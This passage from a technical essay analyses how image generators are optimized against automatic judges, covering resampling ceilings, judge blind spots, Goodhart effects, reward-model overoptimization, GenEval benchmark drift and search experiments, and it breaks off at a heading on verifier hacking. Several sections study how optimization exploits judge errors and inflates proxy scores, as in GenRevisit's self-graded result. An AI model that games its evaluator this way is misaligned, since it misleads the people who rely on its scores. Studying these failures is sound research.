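Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let $a$ be the chance that an image is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that an image is accepted at all. If the developer draws $N$ images and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

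$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one image passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the judge's precision, the share of accepted images that are correct, and it does not depend on $N$. Here $a=0.3\times0.9=0.27$. If the judge accepts 45% of wrong images, $s=0.27+0.7\times0.45=0.585$, and precision is 46%.

| Wrong images accepted | Success with 1 image | With 4 | With 16 | Precision (the ceiling) |
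|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 27% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 9% | 27% | 65% | 81% | 81% |

The judge in the top row is blind, since it accepts correct and wrong images equally often. Generating more images makes it more likely that one passes, but the accepted images are no better than the generator's average. Even with the judge in the bottom row, which rejects 91% of wrong images, accuracy can't exceed 81%.

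Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in programming. Language models wrote solutions to short Python problems, and the judge was the small set of tests that came with each problem. The researchers used a much larger set of tests to determine whether the solutions were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the small set but failed the large one, so several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers from a list, and a faulty solution also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

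In this setting, more sampling never hurts if wrong answers do no harm. Stroebl and colleagues also considered a case where a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best limit was then five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. Programs for easy problems pass within a few attempts, so the remaining problems tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. How quickly this happened varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

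### Random errors and blind spots

The judge that accepts 45% of wrong images could be making random errors, or it could have a blind spot. Its precision is 46% either way, but further effort has a very different effect in each case.

In the random version, every wrong image has a 45% chance of passing each time the judge evaluates it. In the blind version, half of the wrong images have the right objects in the wrong arrangement, and these pass 90% of the time, just like correct images. The other half are missing an object and never pass, so the average pass rate for wrong images is still 45%.

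Asking the judge many times and taking the majority verdict corrects random errors but not blindness. In the random version, a wrong image fails most of its checks and a correct image passes most, so precision approaches 100%. In the blind version, swapped images pass as often as correct ones however many times the judge checks them, so precision stays at 46%.

Repeated checks can lower precision. If every wrong image has a 60% chance of passing, precision starts at 39%. A majority vote over many checks accepts nearly every image, and precision falls to 30%. Iyengar proves more generally that extra checks lower the ceiling if they multiply the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for correct ones. Using different judges may not help much either, since they often make the same mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six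 of eight language-model judges.

The two versions also differ under retraining. Suppose the developer trains the generator to imitate its accepted images, then repeats the process with the new generator. In the random version, correct images are always twice as likely to pass as wrong ones, so each round doubles the odds that an image is correct. Accuracy rises from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77% and 87% over the first four rounds, and continues to rise after that. It can pass the ceiling on resampling because each round starts from a better generator.

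In the blind version, the first round also raises accuracy to 46%, by removing the images with missing objects. The only wrong images left are swapped ones, which the judge passes as often as correct images, so accuracy stays at 46% in further rounds.

Rad and colleagues reach a similar result for GRPO. If $w$ is the share of wrong outputs, their model gives its rate of change as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,w^2(1-w)^2,\qquad J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

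Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. TPR and FPR are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the judge accepts. If $J$ is positive, training eventually removes all errors, and a noisier judge only slows it down. If $J$ is zero, the share of wrong outputs does not change, and if $J$ is negative, it grows. The researchers tested this by training a three-billion-parameter language model to write Python with corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose or fell depending on the sign of $J$.

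The added noise was random, so the experiment provides little evidence about blind spots. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that $J$ can change during training. In the blind version of the image example, $J$ starts at 0.45 and falls to zero as the images with missing objects disappear. A developer who measured the judge's error rates only before training would wrongly expect training to remove all the errors.

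### When the hidden property gets worse

Optimization doesn't have to make arrangement worse, because a red cube on a blue sphere is no harder to fit into a picture than a blue cube on a red sphere. But some hidden properties conflict with ones the judge can see, and optimization makes those hidden properties worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this as a problem of shared resources in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and a constraint limits how much is possible overall. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

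Their main example is a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True quality is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only the first two, and no attribute can go below zero. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, true quality is 16. Moving resources toward the first two raises true quality at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise. It is highest when the first two are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, and by then true quality has fallen to 14.1, less than at the start.

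A limit on how many details an image generator can get right at once might act as such a constraint, though the theorem doesn't show that image generators have one. If a judge rewards extra objects and each extra object makes mistakes in arrangement more likely, optimizing for objects will harm arrangement. In the notation used earlier, training shifts $p(c)$ toward content for which $p(z\mid c)$ is poor. Search experiments can test this by scoring arrangement separately.

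Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm goes away if the optimizer must hold the missing attributes constant. A KL penalty provides part of this protection because it preserves how often each arrangement occurs for given content, but the content can still shift.

### Extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its reference model, without improving in true quality.

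Suppose one image in a million contains a glitch that the judge scores at 10,000, while ordinary images score around zero. If training makes the glitch appear in 1% of images, the average score rises by 100, but true quality does not improve. The KL penalty barely increases, because the other 99% of images are unchanged and the divergence is only about 0.08, less than half of what best-of-2 produces.

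Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed. A very high score can come from high quality or a large error, but light tails make large errors too rare to account for most of the top scores.

Independence is a strong assumption, and even errors that average out can be harmful if their size depends on the output. In one counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution and the judge's error averages zero at every level of quality. But the judge makes errors only on outputs of middling quality and scores the very good and very bad ones exactly. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that happened to get a large positive error. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs goes back to what it was without selection.

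Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, but if 1% of outputs had been the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Stronger searches might find worse cases, and the study did not cover image judges. Some image judges are safe from the failure that heavy tails can cause because their scores have a fixed maximum (CLIP's cosine similarity, for example, cannot exceed 1), but that limit doesn't help them detect composition.

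### How far to optimize

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how true quality changes during optimization. A six-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score, which stood in for true quality, and labeled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of texts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. They measured the distance from the original model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-N, the usual formula for the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

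The gain in gold score closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, the usual form of reward training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 samples, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is gone when the KL divergence is about 7.4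 times as large. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same improvement, so the two methods cannot be compared by KL divergence alone.

The normal model would predict the $\alpha d$ term for best-of-N, since the average top score grows roughly in proportion to $d$. It has no $\beta$ term, which the researchers attribute mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores become less reliable. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality.

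A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. It kept training from going as far, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without it, so stopping early would have achieved the same result. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. The finding is compatible with the result about $p(z\mid c)$, because preserving a hidden property is different from improving overall quality.

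The gold score also combines all properties into one number, so the curves do not show how any single property changes. If the judge cannot see a property and it is unrelated to the content, the selection formula predicts that it will stay constant even while the gold score rises and falls.

### How much a judge can learn from comparisons

Preference judges like HPSv3 improve with more comparisons, and a developer can then safely optimize further against them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

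$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, which the proof assumes is normally distributed, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to constant factors, the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{K,\log M\}}$, and the researchers show that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve this rate.

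The limit has two parts, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. A model that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can't concentrate heavily on the very best outputs, even if it can identify them. A standard inequality limits its gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In the data, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining outputs from average ones. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normally distributed values, whose maximum is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

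Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. $K$ should grow only about as fast as $\log(pM)$, since optimizing further has no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on text, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of up to four billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two curves was not statistically significant. The experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the square root, although the results for the larger proxies did favor the square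 root.

The argument from counting also shows why a rater who cannot see arrangement teaches a judge nothing about it. Write the quality of image $i$ as $u_i+v_i$, where $u_i$ is the value of its content and $v_i$ the value of its arrangement, and suppose for now that the two are independent. A blind rater's choices depend only on the contents and some random noise. If $T$ is the full set of choices, then for every image

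$$\mathbb{E}[v_i\mid T]=\mathbb{E}[v_i]$$

However many comparisons a judge makes without seeing arrangement, the best estimate of each arrangement's value is still the average. A model trained on these comparisons will on average produce arrangements no better than before. If content and arrangement are correlated, the estimate can change, but only by as much as the content predicts. A developer who replaces human raters with a blind model can therefore collect millions of comparisons and still have no direct evidence about arrangement.

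A few raters who can see arrangement could make a large difference. For the gain in arrangement, the same proof applies with $M$ counting only their comparisons and $\sigma$ measuring only how much arrangement varies. If they made 3,000 of the 300,000 comparisons, and $p=1$, the limit would be 4.2 standard deviations, about four fifths of the limit if they had made all 300,000. Actual gains could be much smaller, because a judge trained on the pooled data might treat this 1% as noise. To benefit fully, the developer would have to know which comparisons those raters made.

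## Do generators really outrun their judges?

Developers replace image generators every few months, but the program that judges the images can stay the same for years. The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 test that became a standard way to compare generators. It has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear". Its automatic judge uses an object detector to find the objects, CLIP to identify their colors, and the objects' bounding boxes to check their relative positions. When GenEval came out, this judge agreed with people on 83% of images.

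Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested the same judge on later generators. Eight generators made one image per prompt, and six of them made a second set from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people decided whether each image matched its prompt, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The results below are for the original prompts, with the generators in order of release. The differences come from unrounded scores.

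| Generator | Judge's score | Human score | Human minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

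The judge's scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People rated Gemini the best of the eight generators, but the judge ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers on new generators often report gains of only 2 or 3 points on GenEval, so errors this large can easily decide a comparison. With the longer prompts, people rated 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a newer generator, leaves GenEval out of its main evaluation because of the gap between GenEval scores and human preferences.

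### Why the judge fell behind

Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift". GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and newer generators' images look less and less like those photographs. In one case, Bagel drew a toothbrush in the right place and the detector labeled it a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms and in people's hands, while birds tend to appear in the sky.

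Some of the judge's faults are unrelated to drift. It would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much. It also has trouble separating an object with holes from its background, which can make it misidentify the object's color.

Even a judge whose error rates never changed could show a growing gap. Let $q$ be the share of a generator's images that are correct, $a$ the share of correct images that the judge rejects, and $b$ the share of wrong images that it accepts. The human score exceeds the judge's score by

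$$q\,a-(1-q)\,b$$

For a weak generator, the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancel. A strong generator makes few wrong images for the judge to accept, so almost nothing offsets the correct images that the judge rejects. With $a=20\%$ and $b=19\%$ for all three generators, the formula gives gaps of −2.4 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3.1 for Stable Diffusion XL and 17.3 for Gemini, all close to the actual gaps.

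But fixed error rates can't explain everything. The same rates predict a gap of 17.0 points for Qwen-Image, where the real gap was 11.0. People found Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally accurate, so something other than accuracy must have made Gemini's images harder to judge. Release date doesn't fully explain the gaps either. With the longer prompts, people rated about 95% of images correct for both FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, and Qwen-Image, from 2025, but the judge's scores were 15.7 points too low for FLUX.1-dev and only 7.6 points too low for Qwen-Image.

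A second result from Kamath and colleagues is better evidence of drift. They tested three Qwen vision-language models as judges, one released in August 2024, one in January 2025 and one in September 2025. They asked each judge whether an image matched its prompt and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. They then measured how often a correct image scored higher than a wrong one, which does not depend on how many images are correct. Each judge agreed well with people on generators older than itself, but less well on newer ones.

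Gemini 2.5 Flash Image came out in August 2025, a month before the newest judge, so the evidence for a decline comes from the two older judges. The newest judge did well on the same images, so they were not impossible to judge, even if newer generators make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. The decline was smaller when the judges answered a separate question about each requirement in the prompt.

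### Correct images marked wrong

GenEval's judge was too strict with Gemini's images, rejecting 24.6% of them while people rejected only 6.9%. Even if the judge had caught every image that people rejected, 72% of its rejections would have been mistakes.

A later audit found a similar proportion. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks each image against the prompt, then edits it or generates a new one until it passes. GenEval's judge marked 227 of the system's images wrong, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. These included 32 of the 36 images rejected for position, 75 of the 90 rejected for matching colors to the wrong objects, and all 16 rejected on prompts that only asked for two objects. In several of the examples, the detector had missed an object, such as a baseball bat. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and it did not check the images that GenEval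 had accepted, so the audit cannot show how many of those were wrong.

These errors are not reward hacking. Kamath and colleagues did not use GenEval's judge to select images or train a generator. Optimizing against a judge also tends to push its score above human judgment, but here the score was below it.

A developer who uses an overly strict judge to select images has to generate more of them before one passes. Using the judge for reward training could do more harm, because its wrongful rejections are not random. If the detector recognizes a toothbrush in a hand but not one in the sky, training against it would favor ordinary scenes even when the prompt asks for an unusual one.

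Other judges make the opposite mistake. Bhatnagar compared single images from a reward-trained generator with best-of-16 images from a generator without that training, using a vision-language model to pick the best image. When people checked the results, the best-of-16 images were correct less often, by 5.5 points. With a judge built on an object detector, the gap was about twice as large, because the judge missed more of the correct images from the generator without reward training. With a judge built on a vision-language model, there was no gap, because the judge was similar to the model that picked the images and accepted more of its mistakes.

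### What generators still get wrong

GenEval's prompts are short, so we can't conclude from Gemini's 96.7% that the best generators can already produce any arrangement on request. Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote 800 harder prompts for GenEval 2, each with three to ten requirements. A requirement is an object, a count, an attribute such as a color or material, or a relation. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", for example, has five.

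People checked the same eight generators on half of these prompts. Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best. It met 85.3% of the individual requirements, but only 35.8% of its images met all of their requirements.

Gemini got 58% of the prompts with three requirements completely right, and 4% of those with ten. It met 84.4% of requirements overall, so if its errors were independent and equally likely for every requirement, it would have got 60% and 18% of these prompts right. It did worse than this on the longest prompts, perhaps because they contain more of the difficult requirements, although there were only about 50 images at each length. Gemini got 99% of the requested objects and 91% of the attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and positions.

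Generators are therefore weakest at some of the same things that many judges miss, but they can improve a lot when the judge does check them. Bhatnagar tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that asked for a particular position. A person found a correct image among eight attempts for only 52% of these prompts. GenEval's judge is strict and sometimes wrong, but it measures position directly. After reward training with that judge, a single image was correct for 92% of the prompts.

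### Generators in late 2026

Generators have improved since the 2025 human study, but it is hard to say by how much. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on 801 prompts chosen to be difficult, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the images the test could score. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%, and no open-weight generator exceeded 3.5%.

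GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew each scene by writing code for a web page, reached 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive than Nano Banana Pro's. GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote its prompts. So part of the difficulty is working out what the picture should contain before drawing it. But for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the share of fully correct images fell from 18.4% to 12.5% with the rewritten prompts.

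The prompts were chosen because they are hard for current models, and many test calculation or knowledge more than composition. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a generator gets an ordinary scene right, but they do show that the best generators still have clear limits.

The judge also did poorly on these images. When Hu and colleagues asked a vision-language model 117 of the harder questions directly, its answers matched people's on 68.4% of them. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and a program then did the counting or geometry. The final scores use this second method and leave out images where the marking failed.

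### What a score of 84.3 means

The reported GenEval 2 scores for systems that generate, check and edit in a loop are far higher than any generator's in 2025. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.3 for GenRevisit, whose generator scores 29.0 alone. Mun and colleagues report 71.5 for EPIC, up from 34.2. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports 65.4 for a system that uses GPT-6 as its agent.

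The official score is the geometric mean of the judge's probabilities that each requirement is met, averaged over prompts, not the percentage of prompts that the system got right. If the judge gives nine requirements a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.10, the image scores 0.79 even though it is almost certainly wrong. In the 2025 study, Gemini scored 44.6 by this measure, but people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. An automatic score of 84.3 therefore can't be compared directly with the human figure of 35.8%.

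GenRevisit also used a single judge, a fixed copy of Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge checked every requirement after each step, and the system had to submit the image the judge scored highest. The same model supplied the reward when Wang and colleagues trained the part of the system that plans the edits. It is also the official grader for GenEval 2, and regrading the submitted images with the official program changed the average by less than a millionth of a point. The 84.3 is thus a proxy score that the system was built to raise. No one has reported human labels for the images, though they may well have improved a great deal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's feedback does not guarantee that an image is correct.

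EPIC's result is less circular. EPIC relied mainly on separate tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and matching image regions to text, with a larger Qwen3-VL model for a few of the checks. When Mun and colleagues had that Qwen model do all the checking, the score fell to 63.7. If the gain had come mainly from sharing a model family with the grader, the score should have risen. But this version also stopped sooner, after fewer than half as many image generations and edits, so the change of checker may not be the only cause of the drop.

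Mun and colleagues also asked people to compare EPIC's images with those of other methods on 200 prompts from a different test, DrawBench. Counting ties as half, people preferred EPIC for fit to the prompt in 54% of comparisons with the unaided generator, which was not statistically significant. EPIC's automatic gains were also much smaller on DrawBench than on GenEval 2, so this comparison neither confirms nor refutes the GenEval 2 result.

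A second automatic judge would be an easy partial check. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official grader and InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. Two models can still make the same mistakes, so human labels would be better.

### Where the generator is ahead

Generators can make a wider range of images than fixed judges can reliably assess. GenEval's detector became less reliable on new kinds of images, and the older Qwen judges lost some accuracy on images from generators released only about a year after them.

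Even a poor generator is ahead of its judge on a property that the judge cannot detect. Stable Diffusion 2.1 met only 12% of the position requirements in GenEval 2, but a judge based on CLIP would have difficulty identifying the images that met them.

The stronger judges are more reliable than the generators. On GenEval 2, Qwen3-VL scored a correct image above a wrong one more than 90% of the time, while the best generator got about a third of the prompts right. Checking is easier than generating because a judge only has to notice one mistake, while a generator has to avoid them all. The wrong images in that comparison probably often had several mistakes, which makes them easier to catch than the single changed details that Khan and colleagues used in FOCUS.

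Some models both interpret and generate images, so researchers can compare the two abilities directly. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found a persistent gap between the two across nine such models. According to *GIR-Bench* (2025), models often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when generating one, which would put the judge ahead. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) documents the reverse in models that can accurately draw things they cannot describe. But those models were describing images from memory, whereas a judge has the image in front of it.

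Whether the generator or the judge is better at composition therefore depends largely on which judge a developer chooses. CLIP is worse at it than even old, unreliable generators. A recent vision-language model that checks each requirement separately is usually better than the generator, as long as no one has optimized the images against that model.

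## What happens when search picks images with a blind judge?

Searching with a judge that cannot see arrangement should leave arrangement roughly unchanged, apart from side effects of selecting for other things. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports the most direct test. With the same generator and number of images, search with CLIP did not improve the generator's score for spatial arrangement, while search with a vision-language model raised it by more than a third. Ma and colleagues had earlier found an improvement with CLIP on a different generator, but it may have come from selecting images with fewer missing objects rather than better arrangement.

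### Search algorithms

Researchers in this field often call best-of-N "random search", because every candidate starts from fresh random noise. Local search instead tries to improve a candidate it already has. Ma and colleagues tested two versions of local search. "Zero-order search" generates images from several noises close to the current one, moves to the noise whose image scored highest, and repeats. "Search over paths" makes several versions of each partly finished image by adding different fresh noise, continues each version for a few steps, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

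Beam search suits generators that build an image in stages. Riise and colleagues used Infinity, a two-billion-parameter generator that works from coarse to fine in 13 steps. At each step, their beam search keeps three partial images and tries five continuations of each. It finishes all 15 so the judge can score complete images, then keeps the three highest-scoring continuations. Over 13 steps, this produces 195 images. Because the branches share their early steps, the search needs only 1,365 passes through the generator, compared with 2,535 for 195 separate images.

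These methods raise the judge's score by different amounts. With an aesthetic predictor as the judge, Infinity's average score was 6.06 without search and 7.19 with the best of 390 random images. Beam search reached 7.38 with half as many images and 7.75 with the same number. In Ma and colleagues' tests with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, local search did slightly worse than random search for the same amount of computing. Random search raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38, and the two local methods raised it to 6.33 and 6.31. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to local search having to refine a mediocre starting candidate.

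### Changing only the judge

Riise and colleagues generated 195 images per prompt and kept the one the judge scored highest. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench++, a test of composition with 1,800 prompts in six categories. The test's own automatic scorers then graded the selected images from 0 to 1. A model that answers questions about images graded color and texture, and an object detector called UniDet graded spatial relations and counts.

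| Judge | Color | Texture | Spatial | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of these three | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

ImageReward is a small model trained on human preferences. LLaVA-OneVision is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to assess whether an image fits its prompt.

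Searching with CLIP as the judge left the spatial score at 0.26, the same as without any search. Better images were available, since searching with LLaVA-OneVision raised the score to 0.36. Even that is a modest result for 195 attempts. If every prompt were equally hard, a judge that accepted all the correct images and 62% of the wrong ones would reach 0.36.

With about 300 prompts per category, the standard error of the difference between two spatial scores could be as high as 0.035, so small differences in the table mean little. The ensemble scores 0.29, higher than any of the three judges it combines, but this may well be chance. LLaVA-OneVision's gain of 0.10 is hard to explain by chance. CLIP's true effect on spatial accuracy could be a gain or a loss of a few points.

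CLIP raised the color score from 0.75 to 0.79, even though it is poor at telling which color belongs to which object. It can still detect some other errors, such as a missing object or color, and rejecting images with those errors could explain the gain. Suppose that for the prompt "a green rose and a blue tulip", 75% of the images are right, 5% lack a flower or one of the colors, and 20% have the colors on the wrong flowers. If CLIP rejected all of the 5% and none of the 20%, accuracy would rise to 75/95, or 79%. CLIP's slight sensitivity to attributes in photographs could also have contributed. The benchmark gives only a combined color score, so it cannot separate these explanations.

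By the same reasoning, CLIP should have raised the spatial score too. On GenEval, Infinity included both objects for 78% of the prompts that asked for two. If that rate held here, rejecting every image with a missing object would have raised the spatial score from 0.26 to about 0.33. Instead the score stayed flat, which is slightly worse than we would expect if CLIP were only blind to position. That could be chance, or CLIP may give higher scores to some kind of picture in which the positions are more often wrong.

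The aesthetic predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it can affect composition only as a side effect. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", it chose an attractive image with no ring. Choices like this could explain the lower spatial score even if the generator arranges objects the same way as before.

Riise and colleagues also doubled the sampling temperature, which makes the generator's choices more random and its images more varied. Extra variety should help most with properties that the judge can detect. With ImageReward and beam search, the scores for color, shape, texture and counting rose by 0.01 or 0.02, while the spatial score fell from 0.30 to 0.29. Riise and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature produced more wrong layouts, which ImageReward did not reliably penalize. The results fit the prediction, but changes this small could all be due to chance.

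### The case where CLIP did help

Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the earlier version of the same benchmark, also with UniDet as the spatial scorer. They generated images with FLUX.1-dev and selected from about 64.

| Judge | Spatial score, FLUX.1-dev (Ma and colleagues) | Change | Spatial score, Infinity (Riise and colleagues) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | | 0.26 | |
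| Aesthetic predictor | 0.259 | +0.016 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| CLIP | 0.299 | +0.056 | 0.26 | 0 |
| ImageReward | 0.315 | +0.072 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| Ensemble | 0.304 | +0.061 | 0.29 | +0.03 |

The amount of search can't explain why CLIP helped more here, because Riise and colleagues searched through three times as many images.

The explanation is probably not specific to CLIP either. All four judges, including the aesthetic predictor, did better with FLUX.1-dev than with Infinity, by 0.03 to 0.06. Within each study, every change is measured from the same no-search score. If that score was a little low for FLUX.1-dev or a little high for Infinity, all four changes would shift together. Comparing CLIP with the aesthetic predictor avoids this problem, and the two studies then nearly agree, with CLIP ahead by 0.04 with FLUX.1-dev and by 0.03 with Infinity.

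The generators may also differ in how often they omit an object. If just under 19% of FLUX.1-dev's images lacked an object and CLIP rejected all of them, the spatial score would rise from 0.243 to 0.299 even if CLIP could not detect position. Neither study measured how many of the spatial failures came from missing objects.

Errors by the automatic scorer could have the same effect. UniDet has to find both objects before it can compare their positions, and the previous section showed how often GenEval's detector misses objects. Suppose 30% of images are truly correct and UniDet finds both objects in 80% of those, which gives a score of 0.24. If CLIP selects images with clearer objects and UniDet then finds both in 95%, the score rises to 0.285 with no change in true accuracy. Human labels for the selected images would show how much of the gain was real.

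The rise with FLUX.1-dev therefore shows that a blind judge can improve a composition score, but not that CLIP can select for position. This makes such scores a poor test of whether the judge sees composition.

### A judge that sees colors but not what they belong to

Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match to the theory in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, although their main aim was to make judges faster. They built several judges around the same small language model and gave each a different kind of visual input. One received features from CLIP's image encoder, and another received the compressed image that the generator normally decodes into pixels as its last step.

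They used these judges for best-of-N selection with SANA-Sprint, which generates an image in a single step, and averaged GenEval scores over five random seeds. The column for matching colors covers prompts that assign a color to each of two objects.

| Judge's visual input | Images per prompt | Colors matched to objects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 47.8% | 54.1% |
| Compressed image | 3 | 50.6% | 55.8% |
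| Compressed image | 7 | 49.3% | 59.6% |
| Compressed image | 11 | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| CLIP features | 2 | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| CLIP features | 4 | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| CLIP features | 6 | 64.2% | 69.8% |

When the judge picked from up to 11 candidates using the compressed image as input, accuracy at matching colors to objects hardly changed. But on prompts for a single colored object, selection by the same judge raised accuracy from 87.6% to about 90%. The judge could apparently detect whether a color was present, but not whether it was on the right object.

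The judge with CLIP features doesn't use CLIP's score, which may explain why it succeeded where CLIP failed. Instead, a trained language model takes the features as input, and Koishigarina and colleagues had already found that CLIP's image vectors contain information about binding that the score doesn't capture.

Bucciarelli and colleagues trained all of these judges on labels from GenEval's automatic judge, which also graded the final images, so some of the gain with CLIP features may come from learning that judge's mistakes. The other judge had the same training and still could not select for color matching, which makes its flat result more striking.

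### Verifier hacking

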